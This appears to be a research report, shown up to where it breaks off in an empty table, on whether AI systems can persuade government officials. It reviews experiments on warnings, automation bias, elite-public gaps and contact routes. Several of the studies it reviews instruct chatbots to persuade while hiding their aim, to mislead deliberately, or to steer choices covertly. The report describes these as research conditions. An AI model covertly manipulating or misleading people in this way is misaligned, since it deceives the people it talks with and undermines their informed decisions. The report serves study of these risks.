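Officials expect lobbyists to be selective, so it is useful to know how people respond to an AI they have reason to distrust. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the first of three recent studies, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view and had to stay truthful.

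Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party. This warning reduced the change in belief by 28 percent, and the milder one reduced it by 23 percent. Without a warning, 34 percent of people abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22 percent of those who read the strongest warning.

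Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it matters what a warning reveals. They had 1,500 British adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, presented as outreach from a campaign. Some participants saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. Others saw the same label and the AI's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

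The label alone made no difference, probably because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group realized they were talking with an AI. Seeing the instructions cut the shift in opinion from 12.6 points to 6.3. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but the result for the label suggests that this gives little protection against persuasion.

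Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned participants that someone can instruct a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the shift in political opinions by 48 percent, without significantly reducing trust in AI overall. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

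The 48 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, and warnings reduced it by only about 2 points on average, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so neither figure is exact.

| Warning | Change without it | Change with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 | 28 percent |
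| AI label only (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 | None |
| AI label and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 | 50 percent |
| General warning, with or without the AI's side (Orchinik and Rand) | 8.4 points on average | Varied by topic | 48 percent |
| AI will try to change your mind (*Just the Facts*) | 10.9 points | 9.1 | 17 percent, not significant |

None of these studies had a group that received no persuasion, so the change measured in each includes some that would have happened anyway. The warnings may therefore have removed a larger share of the persuasive effect than the share shown in the table. For example, if 0.2 of the 1.20 points in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study would have happened anyway, the strongest warning reduced the effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34 percent.

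### Why one warning seemed to fail

In the last row of the table, participants who believed a conspiracy theory were warned that the AI would try to change their minds. The warning had no clear effect, but the margin of error is wide, so it could have worked as well as the warnings in the other studies.

If the difference is real, the wording of the warnings may explain it. The conspiracy believers learned only that the AI wanted to change their minds, as an honest doctor might want to do with a patient who smokes. The more effective warnings gave people a reason to doubt the AI's claims, such as political bias, selective evidence or an instruction to hide its purpose. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still moved opinions considerably in Canada and Poland.

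The subject may also affect how well a warning works. Orchinik and Rand point out that their political topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Someone who hears one side of a housing debate has good reason to wonder what the AI left out. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning worked on economic misconceptions, where most experts agree with the AI, so the subject alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers could test this by giving the same warnings to people discussing conspiracy theories and people discussing policy.

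An official talking with a lobbyist's AI would be in much the same position as the participants who were warned, so telling the official that the AI is an advocate might add little. The shift of about 6 points among people who had read the AI's instructions would then be a better starting estimate than 12.6. An official who asks an ordinary chatbot for background has no such reason for caution and would be more like the participants who weren't warned.

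An AI's sponsor could also face consequences beyond failing to persuade. People who had seen the AI's instructions thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A minister who discovered such instructions could stop meeting the company responsible, or ask a regulator to investigate it.

### Arguing back

Warnings also changed how people behaved in the conversation. In the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than simply dismissing the AI. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who had seen the instructions also reported arguing more, although they were not significantly angrier. Thinking of objections may have protected people's opinions, but neither experiment tested this by assigning people to argue.

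Without a warning, people may argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their opinions more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought its position was fixed, so people in the experiments may have seen little point in arguing with it.

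This tendency may not extend to subjects that people care about. Ballot and colleagues found the opposite with health-related conspiracy theories, where participants changed their beliefs less when they knew they were talking to an AI. Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, so they lose little by deferring to the AI.

Officials have more practice at arguing than most people, and often more reason to argue. Judges routinely question lawyers, and ministers expect hostile questions about their decisions. But officials may not question a chatbot they use for research, since they have no reason to see it as an opponent. They could restore some of that scrutiny by asking a colleague to argue the other side before they decide.

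| Trait | Direction of the effect | Size in panel studies | How far panels cover officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the issue | Smaller lead for AI over humans | 7.0 points at the 25th percentile, 5.4 at the 75th; total effects unknown | Poorly, because few participants are specialists |
| Involved in politics | Smaller | Still significant among the most involved | Partly, because officials are involved as a profession |
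| Firm loyalty on a familiar subject | Probably smaller | 2.9 points between opposing AIs in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | Partly, because participants had no public promises to keep |
| Opposes the AI's position | Larger lead for AI over humans | 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement, 3.7 at the 75th | Poorly, because officials may have duties or promises behind their opposition |
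| Doubts the AI's honesty or neutrality | Smaller | About a quarter to a half less | Fairly well for a known advocate, less well for a trusted research tool |
| Trusts AI | Larger | Direction consistent, analysis exploratory | Partly, because an official's trust may depend on the tool and the task |
| Argues back | Probably smaller | No separate estimate | Poorly, because officials argue for a living but may not question a chatbot |

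## What experiments on officials and experts show

Panel members who know a subject well or distrust the AI are only stand-ins for officials. An experiment on officials themselves would be much better evidence, but there appears to be no published trial in which an AI tried to persuade serving officials of anything. Researchers have, however, tested how doctors, officer cadets and judges respond to advice from AI or simpler algorithms, and how officials respond to evidence or arguments from other people.

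### AI advice to professionals

Governments have tested AI on their own staff mainly to see whether it saves time or improves their work. More than 20,000 British civil servants used it for three months to draft documents and summarize meetings, and each saved the equivalent of nearly two working weeks a year, according to the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI affected performance on complex tasks at the Central Bank of Ireland. Neither result shows whether the AI changed anyone's view of a policy. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* addresses that question, chiefly for Germany and Switzerland, but it draws on existing literature, government records and small experiments on the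 models, not on officials.

Doctors have taken part in more informative trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a model that did better than they did, though it had not been instructed to persuade them.

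Experts can also follow an AI that is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Some, randomly selected, had a version whose suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those with the flawed version had significantly lower diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint on the trial, attributes the physicians' errors to automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's advice.

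Experience only partly protects people from this bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (percent) | When it was wrong (percent) | Fall (points) |
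|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 36.8 |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most cases wrong when the suggestions were misleading. The three groups performed about equally well when the suggestions were right, so an official's record of good decisions with a reliable adviser is weak evidence of how they would cope with a bad one.

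Results from medicine also suggest that experts rely less on AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which may also have led them to ignore good advice. Time pressure moved their judgments closer to the AI's suggestion. This matters for ministers and generals, who are usually experienced but often short of time.

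These doctors were all judging test cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers compared clinical notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. An algorithm did little better than guessing at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. Doctors may be more independent with real patients than with test cases, but the result would look the same if the chatbot had simply agreed with what they already thought.

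Evidence from the military is more limited. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, made decisions in an imaginary target identification task with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of when to rely on AI than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same exercise. However, cadets have not yet commanded anyone, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers.

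The main evidence on real decisions with serious consequences comes from judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which judges received recommendations based on the PSA, a score that estimates a defendant's risk before trial. The judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, but other studies in the review found that judges often overrode an algorithm.

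Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70 percent doesn't measure its influence. If they would have matched the score 65 percent of the time without seeing it, it changed about one decision in 20. Another study in the review, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed the algorithm. They seemed to make better use than other judges of facts the algorithm didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. An official with relevant information that an AI lacks may have a similar advantage.

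None of these systems tried to persuade anyone, so the trials are much better evidence about officials who ask a chatbot for background than about officials who face an AI built to persuade.

### Research briefings for Brazilian mayors

The clearest evidence that information can change what officials do comes from briefings given by people rather than AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with the leaders of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are unusually good subjects for studying how individual officials decide, because they are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy.

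The first experiment involved 764 officials, mostly mayors. Each one privately estimated on a tablet how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and then learned the size and location of a real study of such a programme. They could see the study's result by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

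Officials who saw the result moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They paid more for large studies and gave them more weight, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

The second experiment measured policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained that tax reminder letters increase payment and described the supporting research. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials, usually in the finance department, whether their municipality was sending such letters.

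In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities had adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the probability of adoption by 10 percentage points. Since 68 percent of the control group had not adopted it, the persuasion rate is 10 ÷ 68, or about 15 percent. Fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, so the invitation alone raised adoption by only about 4 points.

That effect is modest for a cheap, simple policy, but the study measured a real decision by officials more than a year later, which no AI experiment has done. Beliefs had also changed among the municipalities' tax staff, so the mayors seem to have passed the message on. The source may have contributed to the result, since a trusted association of municipalities organized the session with well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked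 as well.

### How officials weigh evidence

To judge whether officials respond sensibly to evidence, researchers compare them with a simple rule for combining an old belief with a new study:

new belief = w × study result + (1 − w) × old belief, where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the person's estimate before seeing the study, and e is the study's standard error. Suppose a mayor expects reminder letters to raise payment by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and then reads a study that found an increase of only 2. If the study's standard error is also 4, w is 0.5 and the mayor should expect 6 points. If the study was small and its standard error is 8, w falls to 0.2 and the mayor should expect 8.4.

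Officials don't follow this rule closely. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments at development bank workshops and found that policymakers paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was and responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news. Hjort and colleagues' rough calculations likewise suggest that the mayors took less account of a study's size than the rule requires. The researchers found little sign that the mayors favoured good news, but their data could not rule it out.

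If officials treat a small study almost like a large one, an AI could exploit this by citing whichever small studies support its case.

Officials interpret evidence less accurately when it bears on a political question they already have views on. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians user satisfaction figures for two providers of a service and asked which provider did better. When the politicians knew that one provider was public and the other private, their existing attitudes biased their reading of the figures. Those attitudes influenced their answers more as they received more evidence, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

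Dense evidence works well on panels, but it may not work the same way on politicians. With more figures to choose from, a politician can more easily find one that supports what they already think. However, the Danish politicians were interpreting a table on their own. An AI in conversation could point out the figure they had skipped, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that answering a person's reasons directly can work.

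The topic probably explains much of the contrast with Brazil. Few Brazilian mayors had a public position on a particular programme for young children, whereas left and right have long disagreed about private provision of public services.

### Lobbying and inertia

Lobbyists try to change positions that legislators may have to defend, and it is hard to show that they succeed. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments in two American state legislatures, and lobbying had no detectable effect in any of them.

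Legislatures are small, which limits what such experiments can detect. If a lobbyist contacts half the members of a 150-seat chamber, the experiment has about a one in four chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 60 percent. Combining four such experiments would raise that chance to about 70 percent. The null results make large effects unlikely, but an effect as big as the one in Brazil could have gone undetected.

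Officials often fail to act on evidence, even from their own trials. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents, such as clearer wording. The cities had run the trials themselves with a specialist team, so they knew the results and had no outside persuader to distrust. They adopted the tested change in only 27 percent of cases.

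The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes cities adopted. Adoption depended on whether the city was already sending the message. Cities kept the new version 67 percent of the time when a trial had altered an existing message, but continued only 12 percent of the time when the message was new. Officials didn't need persuading to continue a new message, but they had to find the budget and staff for it and fit it into their routine.

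Persuading a minister may not change what the government does. The navy may keep using its old maintenance schedule for patrol ships even after the minister comes to prefer a new one.

### Experts who were paid to persuade each other

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both the persuaders and the people they tried to persuade knew the arguments (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chances of disasters by 2100 from causes such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. They worked alone at first, then exchanged written arguments in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

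The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed these gaps, even among the most active participants.

The participants were arguing about events that nobody could check for decades, so neither side could be proved wrong during the tournament. Many had also thought about these risks for years and had already rejected the other side's main points. Officials are in the same position on some questions, such as whether a rival state intends to attack within ten years, but facts can quickly settle others, such as what a ship costs to run.

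Every persuader in the tournament was human. An AI could have made far more claims, which is how AI beat champion debaters. But the tournament's listeners had months to look things up, so they had less need for a persuader's facts than volunteers in a 14-minute chat.

### Whether panels predict officials

A few researchers have run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. If the two groups respond alike, the results of AI persuasion experiments on panels of ordinary people could apply to officials with little adjustment.

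Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, collected 162 comparisons from 26 studies of how elites and the public responded in experiments. The two groups differed significantly in 39 of them. With 162 tests, about eight would show a significant difference by chance, and after a correction for this, only 19 remained, or 12 percent. The lack of a significant difference in the other 88 percent does not prove that elites respond like everyone else.

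Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the treatments had no significant effect. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public, and 30 on elites. This seriously limits the comparison, because a message that neither group responds to can't show whether they would respond alike to one that works.

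When neither elites nor the public had responded significantly to the treatment, the two groups differed in 7 percent of comparisons. When both had, they differed in 63 percent. The second figure comes from few cases, and selecting significant results tends to pick out chance overestimates, which makes differences look bigger. It also counts differences in either direction, so it doesn't show that elites moved less. But it does show that the 88 percent figure is a poor guide to AI conversations, because those clearly do move the public.

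The elite samples were also small. For example, a conversation about fuel duty might move panel members by 12 points and officials by 6, with answers that have a standard deviation of 30. An experiment with 2,000 panel members and 100 officials, half of each in a control group, would detect that difference only about one time in six. Otherwise, the difference would not be statistically significant, which could be misread as evidence that officials and the public respond alike.

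Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, avoided both problems, because their messages worked and their elite sample was large. They randomly assigned 3,571 people from an online panel to read either nothing or one of five real newspaper columns that argued for libertarian policies. They then repeated the experiment, using four of the columns, on 2,181 American policy professionals, including congressional staff, state legislators, journalists, academics and bankers. The table gives the effect on agreement with the column, in standard deviations.

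| Column | Online panel | Policy professionals | Professionals' effect as a share of the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund railways through user fees | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60 percent |
| Replace income tax with a flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 | 21 percent |
| Give veterans vouchers for private health care | 0.65 | 0.15 | 24 percent |
| Wall Street benefits the public | 0.70 | 0.57 | 82 percent |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.28 | 48 percent |

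Professionals' opinions shifted about half as far as the panel's, and 57 percent as far on the single question the researchers had chosen in advance for each column. Those effects were still substantial. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid for the study and employed two of its three researchers, reported that the share of professionals who agreed with the column rose by 12 percentage points.

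Less careful reading doesn't seem to explain the gap. The professionals spent less time on the columns on average. But *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* shows that they spent about 31 seconds longer than the panel on the column about veterans, which moved them only a quarter as far as it moved the panel. They may have already known the arguments.

This is the best available estimate of how much less professionals respond than a panel, but it covers four columns from one political viewpoint, and professionals' response ranges from a fifth to four fifths of the panel's. Only about 7 percent of the 32,498 people invited took part, and many of them were not officials. Unlike a column, a chatbot can answer objections. Professionals have more objections than other people, so the gap between them and a panel could be smaller for a chatbot.

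### From survey answers to decisions

When officials and the public give similar answers, the design of the survey may be part of the reason. A typical vignette gives everyone the same short description of a crisis and asks them to choose alone. It leaves out most of what distinguishes an official's decision from anyone else's: staff who check facts, colleagues who object, confidential information and the possibility of a later inquiry.

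Some similarities between elites and the public are probably real. Guntermann and Lenz found that the two groups' average answers in control groups correlated at 0.87. In five experiments, Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. Holding office doesn't seem to change people's basic political instincts much, but how officials act when a decision could end their career is a separate question.

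The petition experiments suggest that even a perfect measure of how much an official's opinion changes might be a poor predictor of what the official does.

Real stakes don't necessarily make officials harder to persuade. They give an official reason to check claims and consult others, but they often come with a deadline, and the pathologists relied on the AI more when they had little time. A general with an hour to choose a target may therefore be easier to influence than a cadet answering a questionnaire without time pressure.

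### What officials accept and what they resist

The experiments with human messengers suggest that officials respond to information that is useful to them, easy to act on and politically neutral. Brazilian mayors changed their tax letters after a 45-minute talk. Danish politicians misread simple figures on a subject that divided the parties, American legislators showed no response to lobbying, and experts kept forecasts they had defended for months.

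This comparison has weaknesses, because the studies differ in country, messenger, delay and outcome as well as in how contested the subject was, and no experiment has varied only the last of these. The column on whether Wall Street benefits the public also fits the pattern badly, because that question is contested, yet the column moved professionals almost as far as it moved the panel. Changing an anonymous survey answer has no consequences for the respondent, so how contested the subject is may matter less in a survey than in a vote.

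Inertia seems to limit even uncontested advice. American cities kept using only 12 percent of the new messages they had tested themselves, and the Brazilian briefing had a persuasion rate of about 15 percent. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases a simple, inexpensive idea backed by good evidence usually did not lead to action.

Officials settle many questions that no political party cares about, such as which assumptions go into a cost model or which tests a new radar must pass, and some of these decisions determine who wins a contract years later. A minister who would never abandon a campaign promise after talking with an AI might still accept its suggestion for the inflation rate in a spreadsheet.

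## How an AI conversation could reach an official

A minister can accept an AI's suggestion for an inflation rate only if someone in the ministry has asked an AI for one. In the panel experiments, the researchers connected participants with the AI and nobody screened the contact, whereas senior officials have staff who screen the people and messages that reach them. An AI could still reach an official as an AI assistant the official already uses, by sending an unsolicited message, by using a false identity, or through the official's staff.

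### The official's own assistant

Some officials already ask chatbots for advice. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, caused a public argument by saying that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for "a second opinion" (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). He might ask what others had done, or whether to think the complete opposite. His press secretary said he used the chatbot as a sounding board and gave it no security-sensitive information. Peter Kyle, as British technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why the country's businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

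Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, uses a chatbot. "Chat and I are really close lately," he told reporters in October 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. He was interested in how he makes personal decisions that affect his organization and its readiness. He did not say he had asked a chatbot about combat.

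Journalists report such cases because they are striking, so the cases don't show how common the habit is. A survey of American judges gives a better idea. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, 22 percent used an AI tool in their judicial work at least weekly, 39 percent used one monthly or rarely, and 38 percent never used one. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the judges who didn't reply used AI weekly, the share using it at least weekly would be only 5 percent.

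The judges mostly used AI for legal research, and preferred tools built into legal databases to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a judge asks for relevant cases, there may be little conversation in which to persuade them. But the cases the tool selects can still favour one side, much as the chatbot in the e-book experiment steered people towards sponsored titles.

### A biased assistant and the defence budget

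In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested biased chatbots on a question that officials face every year. They asked 336 American volunteers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 8, whether the country should spend less or more on defence. Each person then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots. The researchers told one chatbot to argue for a smaller budget, one to argue for a larger one, and one to stay neutral. Both persuasive chatbots appealed to careful use of public money. The researchers did not tell participants that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them.

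| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending | Difference from the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for a smaller budget | −0.44 | −0.19, not significant |
| Neutral | −0.25 | – |
| Argued for a larger budget | +0.18 | +0.43 |

The 0.43-point effect equals about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. Wise and colleagues conclude that both persuasive chatbots changed people's choices, but only the one that argued for more spending clearly did better than the neutral chatbot. They also attribute the change to framing alone, since all three chatbots drew on the same accurate facts. That doesn't follow, because two of the chatbots were instructed to persuade and the third was instructed not to.

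The researchers also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the chatbot's argument moved away from its position. About 34 percent of conservatives who heard the case for a smaller budget ended up wanting a larger one, but so did 26 percent of conservatives who talked with the neutral chatbot. With 35 people in each group, that is a difference of three people. Liberals who heard the case for a larger budget were no more likely to cut their preferred spending than liberals in the neutral group. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a biased assistant to backfire with officials whose values clash with its argument.

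The results leave out 178 of the 514 people recruited, some because they sent fewer than six messages. An official who lost interest after two questions would have been left out too. A real assistant also has to wait for the subject to come up, as the covert chatbot did in the eight-week experiment.

### Trust in an assistant that is often wrong

Officials would have some protection if they stopped trusting an assistant that misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on this. In the first two, psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for some students, always wrong for others, and right half the time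 for the rest.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate AI 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. Jones and colleagues treat the two AIs as equally persuasive without feedback, so people apparently couldn't tell which was accurate by talking to them.

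Feedback did not always stop students from following the AI. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the student felt unsure. The AI persuaded 61 percent of the students it had misled four times in a row, although they had seen the correct answer each time, while about 40 percent would have switched by chance. These students rated the AI as often incorrect, but were about as likely to attribute this to honest mistakes as to an instruction to mislead them.

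Officials usually get feedback late, if at all. A tax forecast may take two years to prove wrong, and by then a recession or a change of policy could also explain the error. Some errors surface quickly. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, attributed to a journalist a quotation that ChatGPT had made up, and later apologized, according to *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents. A misquoted person can object, but when a summary of the evidence leaves out the best argument against a policy, nobody is similarly placed to notice.

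The students were probably also easier to mislead than an official would be. The questions were puzzles that most people find hard, the researchers told students not to look anything up, and conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

### Unsolicited messages

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators would answer letters written by a machine. Students wrote letters to state legislators on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, from the left and the right. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced more letters based on the students' examples. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the AI letters.

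The gap in reply rates was statistically significant but small, and it varied by subject. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, and that the AI's letters did slightly better on education. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they did worse, by up to about 4 points. Some legislators told the researchers how they had spotted the fakes. One letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and others mentioned nothing about the district. A few legislators represent so few people that an unfamiliar name was enough to make them suspect a letter was fake.

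These reply rates show that legislators' offices found the AI's letters almost as credible as the students'. They don't show whether a legislator or an assistant read each letter, or whether anyone changed their mind. Fewer than one in five letters of either kind got a reply. That is still far higher than the 1.7 percent of voters who answered one campaign's texts, but legislators have a duty to answer constituents. A general or a judge has no such duty to strangers, and a judge may have to avoid private correspondence about a case.

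In the post *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe describes legislators who debate a constituent at length before realizing that the constituent is only passing on a chatbot's replies. He thinks that "conscientious legislators are the most vulnerable", because they try to answer serious-looking arguments seriously. He gives no count of such cases.

Today's models write far better letters than GPT-3 did, so the mistakes that gave some away in 2020 are a poor guide to what legislators would catch now. Officials may also become more suspicious as AI-written letters become more common. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and more to polls and town meetings. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* found that members of the public disliked AI outreach, but this did not clearly make them less willing to take part in a conversation. However, none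 of them had an official's reasons to refuse.

### False identities

A stranger can get past an official's caution by pretending to be a colleague. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior American officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voices. Many of their targets were current or former senior officials. In a later update, the bureau said the activity went back to 2023, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials*.

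Two cases from 2025 became public in some detail:

- In mid-June, somebody using an artificial version of the voice of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). An American official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", Fortune (2025) reported.
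- Senators, governors and business leaders received messages and calls from somebody posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. SecurityWeek reported that some of them heard a voice that sounded like hers, although the calls did not come from her number. One lawmaker received a request for a list of people whom the president might pardon. Some recipients thought the texts looked legitimate and others found them odd, according to The Independent.

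The impostors reached people whom few strangers could reach, but there is no public sign that they changed anyone's view of a policy. That doesn't seem to have been their purpose. The FBI describes attempts to get into personal accounts, and the later update adds requests for money, documents and introductions. To gain trust, the impostors sometimes talked with a target about a subject the target knew well. A request for a list of pardons comes closest to influencing an official act, but the impostor relied on the authority of the White House instead of an argument.

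The known cases also give a biased picture of how often impersonation works, because officials can report only the attempts they recognize. False identities can fool such people. In *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (June 2026), the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, reported that Russian intelligence services had taken over individual messaging accounts by posing as the apps' support staff, in a campaign aimed at officials, military personnel and journalists. The notice does not mention AI, and handing over a code takes a moment, whereas an impostor who argues for a patrol ship has to stay convincing for a whole conversation. The minister might also mention the conversation to the real colleague the next day.

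### Staff and advisers

An official's staff are easier to reach than the official, and many of them already work with AI. In November 2026 the office of British prime minister Andy Burnham confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of one of his speeches. The government said that nobody had used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*. In the survey of American judges, 40 percent reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and 30 percent reported doing so themselves. One judge in five formally banned AI in chambers, and one in four had no official policy.

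Some staff use AI when making decisions about individuals. Britain's Home Office uses one AI tool to summarize asylum cases and another to search its policies. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that the department's experts had checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. Open Rights Group campaigns against such uses, so it has an interest in a low figure. The count also may not include checks by caseworkers who read the original file. A summary that leaves out part of an applicant's story could affect the decision without any attempt at persuasion.

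Governments differ on how far they let officials use AI. Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (TDs are members of the Irish parliament) that Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to generate answers with AI. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI. A ban is hard to enforce when staff have chatbots on their own phones.

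Staff can weaken an AI's influence by checking its claims and adding their own judgment. Suppose a minister gives equal weight to four advisers. If an AI moves one of them by 12 points, the average advice moves by 3. But if all four consult the same AI and it moves each of them by 12, the average moves by 12, and the minister sees four people agreeing. The minister may also never learn that the argument came from an AI, in which case a warning about AI's selective evidence would not help.

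### Comparing the routes

| Route | Likelihood of contact | Length of conversation | Trust | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
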